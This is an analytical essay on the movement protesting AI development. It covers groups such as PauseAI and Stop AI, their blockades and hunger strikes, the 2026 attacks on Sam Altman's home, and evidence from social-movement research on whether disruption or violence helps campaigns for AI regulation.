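ControlAI began in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI startup Conjecture. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, ControlAI hired a blimp to fly over that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain, and its main achievement has been getting British legislators to sign a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. It is very critical of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, the main funder of AI safety work. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder, so Transformer has a stake in some of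 the disputes it describes.

PauseAI wants a temporary halt to the training of the most powerful general AI systems. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, and it held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Its largest funder is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose March 2023 open letter inspired the group's name. Holly Elmore leads a separate American organisation, PauseAI US. She told Goldman that it vets volunteers and tightly controls its messaging to avoid association with extreme views, and she described its work as "democratic change through democratic means".

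Stop AI wants a permanent international ban. Two people who had been involved in PauseAI founded it in 2024, after PauseAI's leaders refused to let them organise illegal protests. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Stop AI has been hostile to much of the AI safety community as well as to the companies. In February 2025 one of its protesters jumped on stage at a conference of effective altruists, many of whom work on AI risk, and insulted the speaker and the audience.

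PauseAI US says it has not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI was founded. Most moderate groups cannot claim such a clear separation from radicals, but casual news readers may not notice it. The two groups have similar names and both worry about human extinction. Transformer also reports that PauseAI organised a protest in 2024 with the Stop AI founder whom police later sought over threats to OpenAI.

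### Whether to protest at all

Many people who fear an AI catastrophe prefer to work inside companies, governments and think tanks. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits them with helping to secure President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act. Inside the companies, they have won computing power for safety research. But President Trump rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. These reversals are a reason to want more public support, but they don't show that protest would have saved either measure.

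Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer, argued in September 2025 against building a mass movement because he expected crude slogans to dominate it and muddle the policy debate. He also wrote, well before anyone attacked Altman's home, that popular campaigning exposes serious organisations to association with "perceived crackpot protesters". Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, expects that people who understand the problem poorly would overwhelm any alliance with wider anti-AI groups, and gives the argument over data centres' water use as an example.

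PauseAI's leaders share some of these concerns. Felix de Simone, organising director of PauseAI US, points out that climate change became a partisan issue in the United States and says "we need to avoid this outcome at all costs". But he also concluded from climate campaigning that "we shouldn't trust industry", and he objects to safety researchers who think of certain AI companies as the good guys. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, finds hope in the British campaign against the slave trade, which combined lobbying in Parliament with broad public support. That campaign took twenty years to end the trade and about thirty more to abolish slavery, which is too slow for anyone who expects dangerous AI soon.

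Others think lawful protest is too easy to ignore. Elmore has said that PauseAI's protests are often very small because people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Michael Trazzi, who was frustrated after attending one of the group's short protests, told Transformer that activists can pressure a company only if they get its attention immediately, "by coming every day, by actually being annoying".

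### Blockades, hunger strikes and a lockdown in 2025

On February 22, 2025, Stop AI members chained the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it. According to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026), police told them they could continue protesting on a public sidewalk a few feet away, but they refused to move. Police arrested three of them.

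In September, Trazzi went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Guido Reichstadter, one of Stop AI's founders, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He demanded that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, meet him and call for an end to AI development. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that Reichstadter stopped after 30 days without a reply, when his body was "beginning to shut down". The strikes drew some press and online attention. Trazzi took this as a sign of public support, but a hunger strike is likely to draw attention whether or not people agree with it.

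In November, OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Stop AI's other founder was threatening to go to the company's offices and murder people. Stop AI said he had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a member who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. It also said it had warned the authorities and the AI companies about him. He then disappeared, and nobody in Stop AI had seen him by the time of the 2026 trial.

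Stop AI was by then the radical flank of the campaign against AI companies, yet it had reported one of its founders to the police for being too radical. The group has since said that it removed both founders in 2025. But Gazetteer SF described one of them, Reichstadter, as affiliated with Stop AI in 2026, and he spoke at the group's press conference before the trial. This makes it hard for the public to know who belongs to the group.

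### The attacks of April 2026

In the earliest of that month's attacks, someone fired about 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman, and left a note opposing data centres. Gibson had supported rezoning land for one in his district despite strong opposition from residents. His son was at home during the shooting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Opposition Toward OpenAI Brings Two Violent Attacks on CEO’s Home* (2026).

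Three days later, on April 10, someone firebombed Altman's home, setting an exterior gate on fire but injuring nobody. Prosecutors allege that a 20-year-old man from Texas threw the bomb, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Newsmax, lists state charges including two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. Those charges carry 19 years to life in prison. Federal prosecutors have separately charged him with firearm and explosives offences.

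The man accused of the Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5 (ABC Color, *Joven acusado de intentar matar al director de OpenAI, Sam Altman*, 2026). His public defender called the case "a property crime, at best" (KTVU, *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held*). San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, replied that the attack was targeted and that she would have brought the same charges whoever the victim was. In June, police were reported to be trying to identify a woman who might have helped him, though this was a line of inquiry and not an accusation in court (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026).

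The defence also says he was suffering from acute psychosis. On July 8, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, an alternative to ordinary prosecution, but his lawyer was not pursuing it at that stage. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

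His state of mind affects how to classify the attack. Investigators say his writings described AI as a threat to humanity, so the alleged motive was political. But a man in a psychotic crisis who belonged to no group is a poor example of a faction choosing more extreme tactics. Political belief and illness could both have contributed, since an illness may affect how someone acts on a fear that many healthy people share.

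Early on April 12, a passenger in a passing car fired one shot near Altman's home. SFist's *Two Arrested In Shooting Near Sam Altman's Home Following Separate Firebomb Attack* (2026) reports that police arrested a man and a woman on suspicion of negligent discharge of a gun. Police announced no motive and had not confirmed any connection with the firebombing, according to The Federal's *Gunfire near OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*. Broadband Breakfast still attributed both incidents to opposition to OpenAI in its headline. Negligent discharge requires no political motive, and without evidence of one, the shot should not count as an attack on the company.

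### A jail sentence and two occupations

The case over the February 2025 blockade reached a jury in 2026. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, argued that the danger from AI had made the blockade necessary. Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified in her defence. The jury convicted her on all four misdemeanour counts. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Her lawyer said that the judge had dismissed one count, interference with a business, on free speech grounds.

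The protesters' prosecution was under way long before the firebombing in April. In November 2025, someone working on their defence had served Altman on stage with a subpoena to appear at the trial. Jenkins's office prosecuted both cases, and she said the protesters' jury had rejected the idea that protesters may "endanger public safety". The firebombing may have made jurors less sympathetic, though nothing reported from the trial suggests that it did. The sentence was also mild compared with the years in prison that British judges gave Just Stop Oil's organisers.

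Kaufmyn began her sentence on August 14. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who founded the campaign group Evitable, as saying she could become the "Rosa Parks of AI risk". Parks's arrest led to a year-long bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama. Stop AI's press conferences at the opening of Kaufmyn's trial and after her sentence each drew about 20 people. She and her colleagues had already begun moving their protests from company offices to City Hall, because legislators "need to stop those companies".

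The Sunrise Movement, a climate group, and QuitGPT, which opposes AI companies, organised a larger protest that month. On August 10, more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of the building in Washington that houses OpenAI's lobbying office. After two hours police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026). A student organiser's complaints, which *'Stop Stealing Our Future'* (Common Dreams, 2026) also reports, were about jobs, drinking water and the technology industry's spending on elections, and did not include human extinction.

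The occupation was part of a campaign in more than 20 states. Four days later, demonstrators dressed as rogue AI agents, in pink vests and carrying balloons, entered the lobby of OpenAI's office in Bellevue, Washington (Bishop 2026, *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue*). These protests were disruptive but nonviolent, and they make it harder to say which groups form the radical flank of which movement. Sunrise might make PauseAI look moderate to a senator, but the two groups want different things, and a senator could satisfy Sunrise's complaint about drinking water without slowing AI development.

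### How activists and companies responded

Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, said on the day of the firebombing that violence and intimidation "have no place" in the debate. PauseAI disclosed that the suspect had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, one of which it had flagged as ambiguous. The group said none of them contained an explicit call for violence. Discord banned him after the attack.

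Moderates had sometimes distanced themselves from violent rhetoric before this. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, hired a podcast host as its director of public engagement. It parted ways with him after learning that he had once called burning down AI labs the proper response to the danger from AI.

The condemnations didn't satisfy every critic. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter called AI Panic, told Goldman that Elmore had never advocated violence but was "raising the stakes about doom", and that apocalyptic language can radicalise anxious young people. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks it is wrong to blame violence on the existence of groups that want a pause or regulation. He warns that ignoring their concerns could feed resentment and, at the margins, more extreme behaviour.

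Both could be partly right. Someone who believes that a company is about to kill everyone has a stronger motive to attack it than someone who dislikes its products. But almost everyone who hears the warnings remains peaceful, and if the warnings are true, campaigners can't simply stop giving them. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argues that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". If the allegations are true, it didn't work for this suspect, who left Stop AI's forum after the moderators' warning about violence, but nobody can count the people for whom it did work.

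OpenAI said it welcomed "a good faith debate" (Gold, 2026, *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home held without bail*). Altman wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked everyone to calm their rhetoric and tactics. But his head of global policy, Chris Lehane, told the San Francisco Standard that some of the criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers". Duffy reports that Wolfe's impression of Lehane's remarks changed after he read them in full, so the disagreement inside the company was smaller than it first appeared.

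The threats also affected the company's employees, whom OpenAI had long encouraged to take off their badges before leaving the office. After the firebombing, Altman published a photograph of his family, hoping it would dissuade the next attacker.

### Opposition to data centres

People who oppose a data centre near their homes usually object to its use of electricity and water, its effect on the area or the tax breaks it receives. Many would presumably object just as much if it were not used for AI. They therefore belong to a different movement from PauseAI, whose supporters might accept a data centre if nobody used it to train dangerous models.

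This movement is probably larger, and local officials have the power to grant its demands. Data Center Watch, which tracks the opposition, found a "sharp escalation" in activism in the second quarter of 2025, with local groups increasingly coordinating. Particular campaigns have had mixed results. Residents of Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted to limit their officials' power to grant tax incentives to large developments, after OpenAI and Oracle backed a proposed $15 billion data centre there. But the Indianapolis council approved the project in Gibson's district over residents' objections.

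The shooting at Gibson's home can't have caused the Port Washington vote. Residents had voted by April 13, less than a week after the shooting, and a local ballot takes longer than that to arrange. The vote limited subsidies for future projects but did not forbid data centres. It is still binding on officials, unlike ControlAI's statement, which does not bind the legislators who signed it.

Gazetteer SF observes that Stop AI has struggled to gain traction in San Francisco despite the growing outcry over data centres and AI risks. People can evidently dislike the AI industry without joining its most radical opponents. The movements may be drawing closer, since the students in the August occupation linked drinking water to OpenAI's political influence.

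### Looking for an effect of the April attack

McAdam's view that the movement was gaining leverage and Fournes's fear for its reputation both appeared within a week of the firebombing, too soon for either man to rely on measurements of its effect. The activists' accounts are better evidence, though only of the immediate harm to their groups. Elmore flew to Washington to prepare a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and when she landed, reporters were asking her about a firebomb. Sizemore said some Stop AI members were anxious about being associated with the attack. The groups got more attention than usual, but much of it consisted of questions about whether they were to blame.

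Comparing polls from before and after April would not isolate the effect of violence on public opinion. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's surveys in Britain, the share of people who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% in 2023 to 72% in the next survey, two years later. If that trend of about five points a year had continued, the share would have risen by another two or three points in six months without any attack. The difference between two polls of 1,000 people each also has a margin of error of about four points, so the comparison could easily fail to detect a real effect of two points or show one that did not exist.

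More frequent polls would help, but the attack came in a week full of other AI news. That Monday, *The New Yorker* published a report in which insiders described Altman as manipulative. On Thursday, Florida announced an investigation into whether someone had used ChatGPT to plan a mass shooting, and Axios reported that OpenAI was restricting access to a new model because it feared the model's hacking abilities. The firebombing was on Friday. If a poll the following week had found more support for regulation, there would have been at least four possible explanations, and any of the three besides the firebombing could also have made people more sympathetic to PauseAI.

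Figures for membership and donations would have the same problem. PauseAI US had planned its Capitol Hill demonstration before the firebombing, so new members that month could have joined because of the demonstration, the news about OpenAI or the firebombing. The number of bills in Congress or the states would change even more slowly, because legislators may spend months drafting a bill before introducing it. Common Dreams reports that Leading the Future, a political fund that supports the AI industry and opposes regulation, was expected to spend $200 million on the 2026 midterm elections. If bills failed after April, that spending would be at least as plausible a cause as backlash against the firebombing.

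The order of events is also weak evidence that peaceful disruption works. Kaufmyn sees growing concern among prominent people as a sign that her warnings are getting through. By the time she went to jail, more than 1,000 researchers at leading AI labs had signed a letter warning that AI could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. They signed it after Stop AI's blockade, but they work with these systems every day and would probably have been worried without it.

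## Whether the evidence transfers to campaigns for AI regulation

The protests and attacks aimed at AI companies are too recent for anyone to know much about their effects, so campaigners look to other movements for guidance. Members of Stop AI, for example, have cited Chenoweth and Stephan's book to support their commitment to nonviolence. But the book is about uprisings, so its success rates are a poor guide to whether an AI bill will pass. The case against violence applies better to AI campaigns, mostly for reasons that do not depend on those success rates.

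### Removing a government and passing a law

The research on uprisings might support the claims that a large enough peaceful protest for AI regulation would probably win and that violence would do worse. The last two columns of the table show whether each difference between uprisings and AI campaigns weakens or strengthens each claim. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has measured the differences.

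| | Removing a government | Regulating AI | Mass protest would win | Violence would do worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The ruler leaves office | The government stays and passes a law | Weaker | Stronger |
| Who must give way | A ruler and the people who keep him in power | Legislators and several competing companies | Weaker | Stronger |
| The public's leverage | Soldiers and officials can disobey | Voters, staff, investors and chip suppliers can apply pressure | Weaker | Slightly stronger |
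| Judging success | The ruler falls or survives | A law may be weak, unenforced or short-lived | Weaker | Weaker |
| Other states | Seldom have to agree | Must agree if a pause is to hold | Weaker | Stronger |
| Time | Often several years | Perhaps only a few | Weaker | Little change |

A government loses much less by passing a new law than by being removed from power, so it may give way to a far smaller movement than the one that brought down Marcos. It can also only appear to give way. Matthews (2020) points out in *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* that democratic governments can weaken a movement by accepting a few of its demands or giving its leaders official posts. Autocrats have fewer options and more often turn to repression, which can backfire. Violence probably loses a movement more sympathy in a democracy, because the public can see that the attackers had lawful alternatives.

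Soldiers who refuse to fire have decided many uprisings, but they have no part in a dispute over AI. The nearest equivalent is a company's technical staff, who are few, hard to replace and in some cases already worried. An engineer who resigns or briefs a legislator may help the movement more than another hundred marchers would, but has less reason to do either if he or she fears being attacked. The table's entry is only "slightly stronger" because Stephan and Chenoweth did not find a significant difference in defections between violent and nonviolent campaigns.

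Customers can sometimes force a company to back down quickly. Giugni (1998), in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, recounts how Greenpeace called for a boycott of Shell in 1995 over its plan to dispose of the Brent Spar, a North Sea oil installation. Joining was easy because drivers only had to use another filling station. Sales fell, particularly in Germany, and Shell dropped the plan. A boycott works less well against AI development as a whole, because customers or investors who leave OpenAI for a competitor only move money from one developer to another. The supply of advanced AI chips is highly concentrated, which PauseAI UK thinks would make a pause enforceable, but protesters would still have to persuade governments to use this control.

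Success is also harder to recognise. PBS (2023) notes that Chenoweth's data left out causes such as civil rights and women's suffrage because it is hard to tell when they have succeeded or failed. President Biden's executive order on AI looked like a success until his successor rescinded it. If researchers can't agree on which campaigns won, they can't compare the success rates of violent and peaceful ones.

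PauseAI wants a treaty because a pause in one country leaves developers elsewhere free to continue, but protests in London cannot secure a treaty alone. Violence could make a treaty less likely if it led governments to treat AI as a security matter, with more secrecy and less cooperation. Those who expect dangerous AI within a few years may also lack the time to build a mass movement, but this is no reason to expect more from violence, since Kalin's study found that nonviolent movements tend to win sooner.

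### Extinction Rebellion and the 3.5% rule

Extinction Rebellion tried to apply the research on uprisings to a policy campaign. It based a strategy of mass disruption in capital cities partly on Chenoweth's finding that no campaign had failed after mobilising 3.5% of the population. Its American branch claimed that governments facing such resistance "inevitably concede or collapse under the pressure". The speaker's notes for its standard public talk gave a lower figure of 1% to 3%.

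Matthews, who belongs to the movement, checked the campaigns behind the rule and found no nonviolent campaign from the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Australia or New Zealand, all countries where Extinction Rebellion was active. Roger Hallam, a founder of Extinction Rebellion, said of successful mass resistance that "it happens over and over again", but undermined this claim by adding that it was happening in a Western democracy for the first time.

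Chenoweth had been more careful, saying in a 2016 radio interview that "we don't know yet" whether nonviolent action did as well in campaigns over war, nuclear weapons or economic justice, because methods of collecting the data were still undeveloped. Commons Library reports a later warning that the findings may not apply to reform movements. Other people have continued to misstate the rule. An article by Harvard Kennedy School, where Chenoweth teaches, describes it as the observation that most successful movements tend to have reached 3.5%, although Chenoweth's own paper reports that most successful nonviolent movements never did.

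The threshold is also less precise than it looks. Convergence's *Magic Numbers Are No Shortcut to Strategy*, a critique from the activist left, gives the example of the First Intifada, a Palestinian uprising against Israeli occupation. The data list the uprising as a failure, with 150,000 participants in 1990, or 3.45% of the population. Treating the threshold as a law would imply that about 2,000 more participants would have ended the occupation.

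The New European's *The 3.5% rule needs protesting* adds Hong Kong, where organisers counted two million people at a march in 2019, more than a quarter of the population. The police estimate was 338,000, which would still be over 4%. The government eventually withdrew the extradition bill that had started the protests, but refused the movement's wider demands, and Beijing imposed a national security law the next year. The withdrawal is mildly encouraging for policy campaigns, but it followed months of both peaceful marches and violent clashes, so it is hard to say which persuaded the government.

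New Zealand offers a closer comparison to campaigns for AI regulation. In September 2019, about 170,000 people there joined a climate strike, almost exactly 3.5% of the population, and Greenpeace's local branch said this was "enough to change our world". In November, Parliament passed a law setting a net-zero target. But the government had introduced the bill in May, and nearly every member voted for it, so the strike probably made little difference to whether it passed.

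Rupert Read, a spokesperson for Extinction Rebellion, made perhaps the best objection to using 3.5% as a target. He argued that the movements in Chenoweth's data drew huge crowds because they tried to win over a broad part of their country, and that they had never aimed for a percentage. Politics Outdoors' *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025) similarly asks under what circumstances so many people could protest peacefully at all.

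Matthews worries that the rule drew Extinction Rebellion away from tactics that might suit a democracy better, such as lobbying or direct action against fossil fuel producers. Activists often copy a tactic because it is visible. In the 1980s, American students built replica shantytowns on campus to press their colleges to sell investments linked to South Africa. The tactic spread quickly, but its popularity was clearly no evidence that it worked. The sociologist Sarah Soule found that colleges with shantytowns sold these investments more slowly than colleges without them. The shantytowns may not have caused the delay, since students may have built them where trustees were already most stubborn.

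### How long PauseAI UK would need

Britain has about 69 million people, so 3.5% of the population is about 2.4 million. The largest protest PauseAI UK has reported was a march of around 300 people past AI companies' offices in London in February 2026. The group says attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months.

A protest of 300 people would have to double about 13 times to reach 2.4 million (300 × 2¹³ ≈ 2.46 million). At seven months per doubling, that would take a little over seven and a half years.

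| Time to double | Years needed | Threshold reached |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.4 | July 2031 |
| 7 months | 7.6 | September 2033 |
| 12 months | 13.0 | February 2039 |

These dates are extrapolations, not forecasts. About a year before PauseAI UK described its growth, its largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. The trend therefore covers only about three doublings, and the calculation assumes 13 more. Half of the marchers in February came from Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms, and an alliance can produce that kind of jump only once. The growth also could not continue indefinitely, because three years after reaching the threshold the protest would be larger than the population of Britain.

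Growth is also likely to get harder once a group has recruited the people who were already worried, and it takes money. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run and began 2026 with funding only until the end of June. For comparison, Harvard Kennedy School estimates that between 2 million and 4.8 million people joined the "No Kings" protests against President Trump in June 2025. Even the higher figure is only about 1.4% of Americans.

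The target of 2.4 million marchers is also doubtful. Social media has made it easier to gather a crowd, as PBS points out, so a march of that size today might have less organisation behind it than one fifty years ago. A policy campaign may also need far fewer people. The March on Washington in August 1963 drew about 250,000 people, a little over 0.1% of the American population, and Congress passed the Civil Rights Act the following year.

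PauseAI UK has also imagined a much smaller campaign, in which 20 volunteers in each constituency would ask to meet their member of Parliament. Britain has 650 constituencies, so this would take 13,000 people, about 1/185 of the number the 3.5% rule requires. In August 2025, the group published a letter in which more than 60 British politicians criticised Google DeepMind for not giving the government's AI Security Institute access to a model before its release. A couple of months later, the company gave the institute early access to its next major model. It may have planned to do so anyway, but if the letter helped, it did so without mass participation.

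### Gamson's 53 groups

The closest statistical evidence on policy campaigns comes from William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), which studied 53 American groups active between 1800 and 1945. According to Abigail Fuller, he selected them at random from hundreds. That makes his sample less biased towards famous movements than most, although he couldn't include groups that left no records.

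Gamson measured success in two ways. "Acceptance" meant that a group's opponents came to treat it as a legitimate representative of the people it spoke for. "New advantages" meant that those people got what the group wanted for them. Fuller reports that 49% of the groups won most or all of the new advantages they sought. Goldstone (2004) explains that Gamson thought a group could succeed by one measure without achieving any of its policy goals. PauseAI has made some progress towards acceptance, since legislators now meet with it and speak at its events, but acceptance alone will not slow AI development.

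Groups that used force did better than average. Giugni reports that violence was positively correlated with both measures and that some later analyses of the same data found the same. Gamson describes the result more modestly in *Three Perspectives on Three Books* (Williams, Gamson and Tilly, 1981). He reports that fewer than 30% of the groups had been involved in violence, that those that fought had a slightly better than average success rate, and that those that were attacked and didn't fight back all failed.

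These results depend on only 15 groups at most, because fewer than 30% of the 53 were fighters or victims. With eight fighters, for example, one more failure among them would have lowered their success rate by 12.5 percentage points. The victims' failure also doesn't show that they should have fought back, because opponents may prefer to attack groups that are already weak.

Gamson thought violence came from the impatience of people who were gaining strength and expected to win, and he rejected the simple conclusion that it works. Violence was a central strategy for only one or two of the groups. *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance* quotes his 1989 remark that violence is "more a symptom of success than a cause". This is hard to reconcile with the later finding that repeated failure makes protesters more willing to use radical methods, though different movements may turn violent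 for different reasons. If Gamson is right, a small group campaigning for AI regulation would not gain the strength of larger movements by copying their violence.

The later analyses identified other advantages that are easier to apply. Steedly and Foley found that the most important was a goal that did not involve displacing the opponent, followed by the number of allies, the absence of internal factions, specific and limited goals, and finally willingness to use sanctions. A law requiring safety tests would leave AI companies in business, while the permanent ban Stop AI wants would come much closer to displacing them. The temporary halt PauseAI wants falls in between. But this ranking is only a rough guide, because Jack Goldstone's reanalysis cast serious doubt on Gamson's findings and gave more weight to the political situation.

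Studies of labour conflicts disagree about whether violence helps strikers. Giugni cites a study of Italian strikes between 1878 and 1903 in which violent strikes succeeded less often than peaceful ones, and a study of French strikes that found the reverse. A third study, of American labour conflicts up to 1968, found little evidence that violence helped unions. All of these results concern the violent groups' own aims, not the prospects of milder groups. Gamson found no sign that militants improved those prospects.

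### Public opinion and attention

Later research on movements paid more attention to public opinion and to allies in government. In a 2003 review, the sociologist Paul Burstein concluded that public opinion substantially influences policy, and does so more when people consider the issue important. Support for AI regulation in polls may therefore have little effect if few voters think about it when they vote. PauseAI reported that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, said in a February 2026 conversation that she agreed with the group but wanted to see more public support.

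Disruption is one way to draw attention to an issue. Transformer reports that Social Change Lab credits Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads in 2021, with greatly raising the profile of home insulation. More moderate groups then made progress and won policy changes, although Insulate Britain said its own protests had failed. This would be a positive radical flank effect, but energy prices rose steeply in the same period, which gave households another reason to think about insulation.

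A violent attack also attracts attention, but much of it may go to the violence instead of the issue, as it did after the riots Wasow studied and the firebombing of Altman's home.

### When a flank might help or harm an AI campaign

No study has measured a radical flank effect in the movement for AI regulation, so these findings support only inferences about it. A flank seems most likely to help if it is nonviolent and clearly separate from a moderate group that people have heard of. Stop AI is nonviolent and separate from PauseAI. However, PauseAI has described radical activists who widen the range of acceptable opinion as a useful part of the wider effort, and an opponent could quote that against PauseAI.

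The lack of a well-known moderate group may be a bigger obstacle. Any gain might instead go to a respected AI researcher or to a legislator who already has a bill.

Supporters of nonviolent disruption can make a reasonable case. Many people favour regulation without giving it much thought, and a lawful march of a few hundred people reaches few of them, while a blockade by a handful of people may reach millions. In several of the climate experiments, blockades reduced support for the protesters but not for their policies, and a movement with moderate negotiators may be able to withstand that loss. Disruption can also begin within days, which matters to people who think they have only a few years to act.

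The case against disruption is that it may alienate the few people AI campaigners depend on. Climate activists can win without oil engineers' help, but AI regulators need people who understand the systems, many of whom work for the AI companies. The officials who would write the rules may also become less willing to meet anyone connected with the protests. Protests can also reduce support for the policies they demand, as happened in the French and Danish experiments.

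On balance, a movement could reasonably risk an occasional peaceful blockade of a company's office, provided that the moderates distance themselves from it. Blocking commuters is probably a worse choice, because it angers people who have no say over AI and makes the link to the movement's demand harder to see.

Injuring someone is a different matter. In the racial justice protests of 2020, peaceful events far outnumbered violent ones. The AI movement has held no protests on that scale, so a firebomb at Altman's house may be the only thing many voters have heard about it.

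### Whether fear of catastrophe justifies violence

Some critics claim that anyone who truly expected AI to kill everyone would be attacking AI companies. From this, some conclude that peaceful campaigners do not believe their own warnings, and others that the warnings are bound to produce violence. Both conclusions depend on the assumptions that people who foresee a catastrophe will do anything that might prevent it, and that violence might prevent this one.

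The first assumption is false for most people. Very few opponents of abortion turned to killing, even though many thought they were witnessing mass murder. People can believe a disaster is coming and still think murder is wrong.

Even someone who judges actions only by their results must consider whether violence would make the catastrophe more or less likely, and the size of the catastrophe is not evidence either way. A larger catastrophe does make it more harmful to be wrong about the effect of violence. If the chance that AI kills all eight billion people is 10%, and the backlash to an attack raises it to 10.1%, the attack adds eight million expected deaths.

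There are good reasons to think violence would not reduce the risk from advanced AI. Several companies, in more than one country, are developing it. If an attack completely stops a leading company that is three months ahead, the next company reaches the same point three months later, or perhaps sooner if it hires the first company's staff.

The attack would also invite repression of peaceful campaigners, which the clinic killings helped bring about in their case. Employees who might have reported a danger would have reason to distrust the movement, and companies or governments could use the threat to justify more secrecy. The delay from the attack would be short, but the loss of trust and public oversight might last for years.

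Someone who still believes that violence would help has reason to ask why almost everyone who shares the fear disagrees. If 100,000 people consider whether to use violence and one in 10,000 gets it badly wrong, ten people will mistakenly decide to act. A solitary attacker is therefore more likely to have made a mistake than to have seen something everyone else missed.

AI campaigners have hardly tried lawful methods on a large scale. PauseAI, for example, spent less than $600,000 in its first three years. Violence could also make things worse. Both points weaken an argument a defender of violence might make, that lawful campaigning has not stopped the race to build advanced AI, so even a small chance that violence would work is worth taking. Malm argues in a similar way for sabotage against fossil fuels.

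The men who killed abortion doctors believed that a particular doctor was about to kill particular children, and that killing the doctor would save them. Even on those terms, the attacks achieved little. An attack on an AI company has a much weaker link to the harm it is supposed to prevent, because that harm is uncertain and in the future, no single engineer would cause it, and many of the people at risk from the attack may be trying to make the systems safer.

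Someone can also expect a catastrophe and want governments to use force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argued in *Time* in 2023 that states should enforce an international ban on large AI training runs, with military strikes on data centres if necessary. His proposal has serious dangers, including war between nuclear powers. But a state-enforced ban could bind every developer, while a private attack on one company would leave its rivals free to continue.
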